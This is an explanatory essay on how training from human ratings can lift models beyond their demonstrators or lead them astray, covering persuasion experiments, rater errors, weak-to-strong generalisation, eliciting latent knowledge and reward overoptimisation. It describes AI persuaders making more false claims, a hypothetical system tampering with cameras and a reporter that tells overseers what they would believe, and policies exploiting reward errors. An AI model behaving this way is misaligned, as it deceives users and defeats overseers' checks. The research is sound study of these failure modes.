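The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move with the probability it learned in training. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. This helps when players make different mistakes. Suppose three players each find the right move in some position 60% of the time, and otherwise make a blunder that the other two never make. A model trained on all three learns to give the right move a probability of 60% and each blunder about 13%. At temperature 1 it does as well as any one of the players, but near zero it almost always plays the right move.

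Low temperature thus works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that without it, a model that reproduces its data perfectly can never beat the best player in those data, if every player contributes equally to every position. The model's results are then the average of the players' results.

The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model trained only on players rated 1000 or below, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points in an average position and by more than 5 points in some. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Lowering the temperature acts like a vote among them, which removes blunders that few of them share. If most of the players made the same blunder in some position, a model at low temperature would make it every time.

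This may be why the third model failed to improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They found that moves were less varied in the set of games by players rated up to 1500, although they could measure this only in common positions.

The models outperformed every player in their training data, not just a typical one. They were still far weaker than the best humans, and the model trained only on players rated up to 1000 would lose more games than it won against Stockfish's lowest level. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

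The result makes it harder to claim that feedback took an agent past its demonstrators, since an agent that began by imitating several people might owe part of its advantage to this kind of vote. A fair test includes an agent that only imitates. Ibarz and colleagues ran such a test, and the agents that also learned from comparisons did better than the imitation-only agents on most of the nine games.

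### Summaries that readers preferred

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison with language models. The models summarised Reddit posts, and the demonstrators were the people who had written the posts and added their own short summaries. One model learned to imitate these summaries and was then trained with a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons. Raters preferred its summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate. In this case feedback was clearly the reason the model surpassed its demonstrators, and it improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did.

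Raters' preferences were used both to train the models and as the main measure of success, so the 61% measures approval. For example, the trained models tended to write longer summaries, which raters tended to like. After an adjustment for length, raters still preferred the largest feedback-trained model's summaries about 65% of the time.

Approval is probably a fair guide to success on this task, because the post is short enough for a rater to read and check the summary against. But the demonstrators were members of the public adding a line or two to their own posts, with no particular reason to do it well. The model outperformed these demonstrators, but the experiment leaves open how it would compare with a professional editor.

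### Training a model to persuade

The goal of persuasion is to change the listener's opinion, so a change in opinion directly measures success. A system trained on such changes can't win approval without succeeding at the task, though it may still persuade people by telling them things that aren't true.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained on this signal. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with language models about political issues and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a listener's rating would move. In new conversations, the language model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one to send. This is the best-of-n selection described in the previous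 section, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

They compared this with imitation, which meant fine-tuning models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the average effects on two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
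| Selection by the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |

Selection raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, enough to match or beat a much larger commercial model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, selection added only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suspect this is because those models' drafts were too similar.

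Here human responses improved performance where imitation did not, and accuracy fell. In the conditions that the researchers identified as most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims may not themselves have persuaded people. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims in a conversation, and models that made more claims tended to make less accurate ones. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent information, its accuracy dropped but its persuasiveness did not rise.

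None of the persuaders in these experiments were human, so the results cannot place a trained model above or below an expert.

### AI and expert persuaders

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with experts. It matched listeners with either a person or a leading AI model for a typed conversation about a British policy issue. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and some prepared for weeks. They included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

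| Human persuaders | Their effect on listeners (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. In the experiments with debaters and members of the public, no individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

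The AI was also better than the canvassers at getting people to act. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence and talking to the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

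This comes closer to the third bar, beating the best human, than any other experiment here. It covers only typed conversations between strangers, and the researchers note that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better. They also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and this may have slowed people down.

The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is much weaker evidence about learning from human feedback, because they told existing models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 how to argue, without training them to persuade. Human responses did influence the instructions, since supplying plenty of information had been the most persuasive strategy in the 2025 experiments. The models' developers may also have used human ratings in training, but the experiment can't separate the effect of those ratings from that of everything else the models had learned.

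Much of the AI's advantage came from speed, which language models have without training on human ratings. The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Developers' training may matter too. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers believed to be the same size. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about how the training differed for outsiders to tell whether human ratings caused either change.

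Listeners in the 2026 experiments could judge how much a conversation had changed their views, but not how accurate it had been. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. A developer who trained an AI tutor on how much its students felt they had learned could expect the same problem, because students would rate false explanations about as highly as correct ones.

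## Errors in human ratings and whether training removes them

All raters make mistakes, and whether a system trained on their ratings repeats them depends mostly on the kind of mistake. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the output. A tired rater skips a line or clicks the wrong button, and the next rater is no more likely than usual to go wrong on the same answer. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the output. If a confident tone makes a wrong answer convincing, it will probably convince many raters.

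### What more raters can and cannot fix

Suppose raters mark answers as right or wrong, and each rater is correct 70% of the time. In one group, the raters' errors are independent. In another, all the raters misjudge the same 20% of answers, and each is correct on 87.5% of the rest, with independent errors, which also comes to 70% overall. The table shows how often a majority vote is correct for each group.

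| Number of raters | Independent errors | Same 20% of answers fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

Five independent raters reach 84% accuracy by majority vote because the vote is wrong only when at least three of them misjudge the same answer. In the other group, adding raters removes almost all the random errors, but the vote's accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

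Someone who knew only how often the raters agreed might well trust the wrong group. Two raters give the same verdict 58% of the time in the independent group and 82.5% of the time in the other, partly because raters in the second group agree about every answer that fools them both.

Random errors partly cancel when a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. Suppose raters who compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one choose the accurate one 70% of the time, and nothing about the answers predicts which comparisons they get wrong. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% chance of being chosen corresponds to a score 0.85 points higher. A reward model that can recognise accuracy will therefore learn to give accurate answers higher scores, and will rank every such pair correctly even though its raters got 30% of them wrong.

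Now suppose that the inaccurate answers sound more confident, and that raters choose the accurate answer only 40% of the time. The reward model learns to score the confident answers 0.41 points higher, so it ranks every pair the wrong way round. Training has then raised the error rate from 60% to 100%. Collecting more ratings would only make the estimate of that 0.41-point lead more precise.

### What agreement between raters shows

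The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, raters agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves about 73% of the time.

These figures are consistent with very different levels of accuracy. If every comparison had a right answer and raters erred independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. But if all raters got the same 20% of comparisons wrong and erred independently on the rest, 73% agreement would mean that each was right only about 63% of the time. Many comparisons also have no right answer because they depend on taste.

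Agreement between raters varies with what they have to check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in language model output. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers scored 0.94 for whether the model had refused a reasonable request and 0.64 for whether the answer contained a factual error, which takes more work to check.

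### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues also asked a separate group to give the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using their own criteria. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's text lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on these scores would have penalised them only lightly.

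To see what makes raters miss factual errors, the researchers gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the answers for errors. The researchers carefully annotated a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

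| Style of answer | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles by error rate in exactly the opposite order to the researchers. They found the most errors in the hesitant answers, which actually had the fewest, perhaps because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. In the assertive answers, the crowdworkers marked about one error for every eleven that the researchers' rate implies. Taking a vote among such raters would not correct these misjudgements.

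The researchers' own figures are rough because they annotated 300 answers, about 60 in each style (they also varied how complex the language was), and knew what they were testing. Still, the gap between their rates and the crowdworkers' is too wide for small samples alone to explain.

Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, since raters may perceive a good answer as more assertive. Raters preferred longer answers up to the point where the text became repetitive.

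Raters' overall impression of an answer can also affect how they judge specific faults. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer a model had written for a completely different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression and then find faults to match it. If so, asking raters to score accuracy and style separately would not fully separate the two.

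### Wrong answers that people accept

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people catch wrong answers to questions of varying difficulty. The questions covered addition, anagrams, cities, science, and practical jobs such as reformatting a timetable. Participants saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

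Participants accepted wrong answers as correct at almost every level of difficulty. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where they rarely did so. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, even if they would never have found the word. But few people know the largest city within 98 kilometres of Altea, a town in Spain, so they have to judge a model's answer by how plausible it looks. Participants could generally tell which questions were hard, but they still often accepted wrong answers to them.

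The same study compared 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023. The larger models, and those fine-tuned to follow instructions, gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, because they had largely stopped avoiding questions. Early versions of GPT-3 often replied with text that was obviously not an answer, whereas GPT-4 nearly always answered. Raters easily recognise such non-answers, so they may have caught a smaller share of the newer models' failures without becoming worse at judging. Zhou and colleagues sort participants' mistakes by question difficulty, so their result doesn't show that people judge a larger model's wrong answers less accurately than a smaller model's. They also left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning techniques, which most leading models now do.

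Most of the participants were not experts. Better raters can remove errors that adding more raters cannot, and the careful annotation by Hosking and colleagues shows that the difference can be large. They suggest using a hand-picked pool of trained and motivated raters. But experts share training and habits of thought, so they can also make the same errors. A panel of twenty professional Go players might have been as puzzled by AlphaGo's move 37 as the commentators were.

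### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A language model might also correct its raters' mistakes by using what it learned in earlier training, which covered far more text than any rater has read. If it learns from the ratings that the task is to give true answers, it might give them even where the raters would have marked them wrong. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

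Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI. They wanted to know what would happen when people supervise models more capable than themselves, and since no such models existed for most tasks, they used a small model in place of the human. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task, then let it label new examples. It makes mistakes, and these become the weak labels.
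2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do. This score is the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels is right 74% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time, the student has recovered 14 of the 20 points between the supervisor and that ceiling. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 70%. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%.

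The student can surpass its supervisor in this experiment because it already has abilities from its earlier training. Burns and colleagues say the supervisor only needs to draw out these abilities, not teach new ones. A high PGR would therefore show that flawed feedback need not hold a capable model back, but not that the feedback made the model capable.

### Results on language tasks, chess and reward modelling

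The researchers used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been trained only on raw data. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The student did better than its supervisor in nearly every pairing, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the task.

The language tasks were 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted into yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny by comparison, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

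For chess, the models had to give the best first move in a puzzle. A student only a little stronger than its supervisor could recover over 40% of the gap. Students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, and for any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. Training in stages helped, with the small model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for a larger one still. Staged training made little difference on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

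The reward-modelling task used comparisons OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT. A small model learned to predict which of two replies people preferred, and the student learned from its predictions. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest of the three to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues took the result as a sign that RLHF might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Training the student first on the conversation text, without the preferences, raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

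The "correct" labels for reward modelling were human preferences. A student with a PGR of 100% would have matched a model trained directly on people's choices, including any systematic errors in those choices. The experiment therefore measures how well a large model can recover human approval from a small model's poor predictions of it. It does not test whether a model can learn to succeed at a task from human approval of its answers.

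### Letting the student disagree

On the language tasks, the researchers found a way to recover much more of the gap. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from a weak label. They added a second term, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat{f})$$

Here f is the probability that the student gives to "yes", w is the weak label, and f̂ is the student's answer rounded to yes or no. CE, the cross-entropy, is the penalty for giving a low probability to the target. The weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts. If the weak label is a definite "no", the student leans towards "yes", and α is 0.75, the two terms together pull the student towards a 75% probability of "yes", so it keeps its answer. α starts at zero and rises early in training, which gives the student time to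 learn from the labels what the task is.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the method slightly reduced performance when the student was small, and it failed on some datasets. It also relies on the student's confident answers being mostly right, because the added term keeps training from correcting confident mistakes.

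### Which errors a student copies

Burns and colleagues studied what makes a student repeat mistakes by comparing labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of science questions, each of which is a long list of numbers. The weak supervisor could use only some of the numbers, while the student could use all of them and so had all the information it needed to reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly.

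The student hardly improved on this supervisor, because it learned to make the same mistakes. When the researchers instead randomly flipped some of the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the errors were added, so training removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's original mistakes, as the voting example predicts.

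Fine-tuning whole models gave the same result. With the same number of wrong labels, students began copying the errors much sooner when the errors were all on the longest questions than when they were random. A model can easily detect length, so the errors of a rater biased by length are especially easy to learn.

Whether an error is predictable or effectively random may also depend on the learner. Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a small model's peculiar mistakes may be hard for a large model to fit, at least from limited data.

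This is encouraging only if human mistakes are just as hard to imitate, and they may well be easier. Language models learn from far more text by humans than by small language models, and the human text includes people's misconceptions and the arguments that tend to persuade them. To test what would happen if the supervisor were easy to imitate, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's verdict. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, though the result varied greatly between tasks.

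### Predicting the rater instead of the truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes how a capable learner could go wrong by becoming too good at predicting people. It sets out the problem in a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond.

The system, called the SmartVault, controls a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the security camera would show if the system followed a given plan. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for a plan whose predicted video people would approve of. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe. Others might let a thief swap it for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the video would look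 equally good.

To predict what the camera will show after somebody tampers with it, the predictor must in some sense take the tampering into account. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore imagine adding a reporter, a component that has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases that people cannot judge.

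Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into terms people use. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple cases that belief is true, so both give the same answers. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

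Mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos, and 50 of them contain a trick that fools the labellers but that the predictor detects. The direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels, and training counts each disagreement as an error. The human simulator matches all 10,000. If the labellers corrected the 50 labels, both reporters would match every label, so the labels still wouldn't favour the direct translator.

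A simulator can predict systematic errors in human ratings, such as people being fooled by a good fake, but not that a labeller will press the wrong key on a particular video. More data makes the problem of systematic errors worse, because it helps the model learn what fools people.

The objection applies directly to RLHF, because developers train reward models to predict what raters will choose. A perfect reward model would be a human simulator, reproducing the raters' mistakes along with their good judgments. Developers have to hope that an imperfect model learns what the raters were trying to reward without learning their mistakes.

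Christiano, Cotra and Xu reason about the worst case and don't claim that training would necessarily produce the simulator. One person proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a plausible situation in which it fails. A method that might produce either the simulator or the honest reporter counts as a failure, even if the honest one is more likely. This standard is reasonable for a system that could do great harm if it misled people, but we can learn little from it about how often ordinary training goes wrong.

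### Replies to the objection

Translation may be easier to learn than simulation, which is one reason for optimism. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so an honest reporter only has to report this, while a simulator also has to predict what a person would think. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the honest reporter. But a model trained on human text has already learned a great deal about what people think, so simulation might take little extra work.

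The best experimental evidence for the optimistic view is that larger students tend not to copy mistakes. Another result suggests that a model trained on bad labels may represent the truth better than its answers indicate. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out the correct answers. The probe was right 72% of the time on the base model, 78% on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels, and 82% on a model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from inside the model, but the researchers still needed correct labels to train the probe.

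The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to rule out the simulator directly by training a reporter that is no use for predicting what people will believe. In one version, a second model tries to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity. If it succeeds, the reporter may be a simulator. But people are usually right about simple things, so an honest reporter that represents where the diamond is would also help to predict where people think it is, and the test could penalise honesty too.

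Developers could also train only on cases that raters can judge reliably. This removes the mistakes that favour a simulator, but the model then has to apply what it has learned to harder cases. Burns and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, then giving them puzzles of all levels. The models improved on average, and often improved even on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or above, they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. In their language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full range, although including harder examples in training generally raised accuracy.

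### Later theory and experiments

*A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* proves that a stronger model can learn from weaker feedback without losing its superior abilities, by drawing on knowledge it already has. It treats the problem as transfer learning, which means applying knowledge from one setting to another.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more critical of existing methods, and finds that all three it examines, including the brief fine-tuning on weak labels that Burns and colleagues used, fall short of its criteria. It proves that the fine-tuning method is not "consistent", meaning that the strong model's answers would not approach the truth even with unlimited data. The method blends what the strong model learned earlier with the weak labels, and both may be biased. If the first source overestimates a quantity by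 3 and the second underestimates it by 2, a blend of 40% of the first and 60% of the second gives the right answer, but nobody could choose those proportions without already knowing the answer. If both overestimate the quantity, no blend gives the right answer. The paper proposes an alternative with better theoretical properties, but describes it as impractical.

The two works are consistent, because a goal can be achievable even if a particular method doesn't achieve it. The criticism doesn't undermine the measured gains either, because a student can be considerably better than its supervisor without ever converging on the truth, as the 2023 experiments found. But developers cannot assume that gathering more weak labels will eventually correct the remaining errors.

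*Critique-GRPO* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on improved solutions written by a weaker version of the same model. Qwen3-8B then solved 65.55% of problems on average, compared with 63.75% after a form of reinforcement learning that did not use these solutions. A weaker teacher can therefore help a stronger student, but this teacher had the correct answers, and critiques based on them, when it wrote its solutions. The gain may depend on that access, since a human rater with an answer key would also make far fewer mistakes.

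Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated the mistakes of small models. The students had also probably seen many of the tasks before, because internet text includes school science questions and discussions of ethics. The weak labels may therefore only have elicited knowledge the students had already learned from human writing. Knowledge that no human has written down could be harder to elicit.

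They checked the second possibility with image recognition. The student was an image model that had learned from unlabelled pictures, and the supervisor was AlexNet, a model from 2012. AlexNet identified 56.6% of images correctly. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which is a PGR of about 42%. So a student can surpass its supervisor on a task it has never seen anybody do. But AlexNet's mistakes, like those of a small language model, may be very different from a person's.

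When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it moved from learning the task to learning the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before it had gone through the training examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks, but identifying that moment required the correct answers. Developers who rely on human ratings because nobody has the correct answers would see only that the model increasingly agreed with its raters.

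## Why optimising approval can favour appearance over success

Raters' shared mistakes would do limited damage if a policy only repeated them as often as they happened to occur. According to the pessimistic argument, training instead makes the policy produce more and more of whatever raters overrate. The argument runs:

1. Training selects for approval.
2. Approval depends partly on features of the output other than success.
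3. Some of those features are cheaper to improve than success.
4. So enough optimisation shifts the policy's effort towards them.

RLHF selects for approval by design, as long as the reward model predicts approval accurately. Developers can weaken this selection with a heavy KL penalty or by basing part of the reward on automatic checks.

The premise about other features holds only if raters make systematic errors, such as tending to prefer the more confident-sounding of two equally good answers. A feature that merely accompanies success does not satisfy the premise. If raters like citations because they check them and find that they support the answer, a policy gains nothing by adding irrelevant ones.

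Whether such features are easier to achieve than success depends on the task and the policy. A language model can learn to sound confident with little training, but it can't learn to prove a theorem far beyond its ability. On a simple question, though, the right answer may be the easiest way to win approval. For a model that knows the capital of France, naming Paris would be easier than arguing convincingly for Lyon.

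The conclusion also depends on a trade-off between substance and appearance. If a policy could improve both without limit, training would not have to neglect either. In practice, answers have limited length, training ends at some point, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can change in total.

### Dividing effort between substance and appearance

A simple model shows how the choice might go. A policy has one unit of effort. It puts a share x into substance, meaning whatever makes the output successful, and the remaining 1 − x into appearance. Approval is

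$$a\sqrt{x}+b\sqrt{1-x}$$

where a is the approval that substance earns and b the approval that appearance earns. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the effort gives only twice the result. Approval is highest when moving a little effort from one use to the other no longer changes it, which happens when a/√x equals b/√(1 − x). The best share for substance is therefore

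$$x=\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

The table shows the results for b = 1, with √x as the measure of success.

| a | Share for substance | Success | Approval | Approval if all effort went into substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.89 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.50 |

Harder tasks probably have a lower a, because the same effort produces less real quality and raters notice less of it. Optimising approval therefore shifts more effort towards appearance on these tasks. A policy that put all its effort into substance would also lose more of the approval it could have had, 55% when a is 0.5 compared with 11% when a is 2.

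Developers can counter this by helping raters recognise substance, which raises a, or by teaching them to disregard appearance, which lowers b. In the last row of the table, doubling a or halving b would bring the share for substance back to 50%.

Training on approval can lower the share of effort a policy puts into substance without making its output worse. Suppose a policy began by imitating demonstrators who put 80% of their effort into substance, and training cut this to 20%. Success would fall from 0.89 to 0.45. If training also made the policy four times as productive, success would return to 0.89, but it could have been much higher had the policy put more of its effort into substance.

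The model assumes that substance and appearance compete, but they don't always. For example, setting out an argument clearly makes it look better and can also expose its mistakes. The model's result also depends on diminishing returns. If approval were ax + b(1 − x), the policy would put all its effort into whichever had the larger coefficient, and a small change in the raters could switch it from one extreme to the other.

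### When optimising an imperfect measure does no harm

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong, because some imperfect measures remain useful however hard one optimises them.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat an output's score as the sum of its success and an error. They prove that the average success of the best policy grows without bound as developers relax the KL penalty, provided that the error is independent of success, both have light tails, and success has no upper limit. Part of the gain in score is always error, as with the best of 16 answers, but the rest is a gain in success.

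A distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rare quickly, as they do in a normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if they become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails, since a few days of very large gains or losses can outweigh years of ordinary trading.

Heavy-tailed errors defeat the KL penalty because a policy can raise its average score by making enormous errors more frequent, even if they stay rare. Suppose the starting policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, so scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A new policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 1 point on average. Its KL distance from the starting policy is only about 0.013. If the new policy instead produced scores above a million once in a million outputs, it would still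 gain at least 1 point, with a distance of about 0.00003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 1 point on average would require a distance of at least 0.5.

If the enormous scores are errors, the outputs that earn them are no more successful than the rest, and almost all the other outputs are what the starting policy would have produced anyway. The average score can therefore rise without limit while average success stays where it was. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They found the same pattern when they replaced the KL penalty with a cut-off and kept only outputs that scored above it. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the cut-off eventually brought average success back to the starting level, because a single huge error is the most likely explanation for an extremely high score.

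These results prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the score and the distance would more likely grow together, and success might grow with them. They worry more about developers holding the KL distance at a fixed value. Once the score is large, a policy held at a fixed distance raises the score more by making its rare errors more extreme than by preserving the quality of its other answers.

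Capping the reward prevents the catastrophe but can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

To see whether real reward models' scores have heavy tails, the researchers had two open models score tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, but one model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that would earn extreme scores. If a policy used the best string they found in 1% of its answers, it would gain only 0.026 points while moving a KL distance of 13.35. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

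The independence condition is harder to meet, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They also show that it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of success. In their example, success follows a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation above or below average, but for those in between, it includes an error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores go to middling outputs with large positive errors. However high a score developers require, the outputs that reach it are on average no more than one standard deviation better than usual. Raters could plausibly make such errors if they are sure about obviously good and bad work but guess about the rest.

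### Optimising against a synthetic judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before the outcome gets worse. A 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT served as the "gold" judge in place of human raters. It scored the answers in 100,000 pairs and always marked the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing.

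They then optimised a policy against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of n. For each they recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL distance, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

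R is the gain in gold score. The coefficient α describes how fast the score rises at first, β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it, and each method has its own values for both. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain under best-of-n selection peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d reaches 5. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the β term grows only with the logarithm of d, so the decline is slower.

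The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. In both formulas the loss eventually grows without limit, but this is an extrapolation because the experiments covered only a limited range of distances.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under optimisation. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that more capable policies don't exploit the proxy faster. This is weak evidence, since only two sizes were compared. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score attainable at a given distance, though the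 researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

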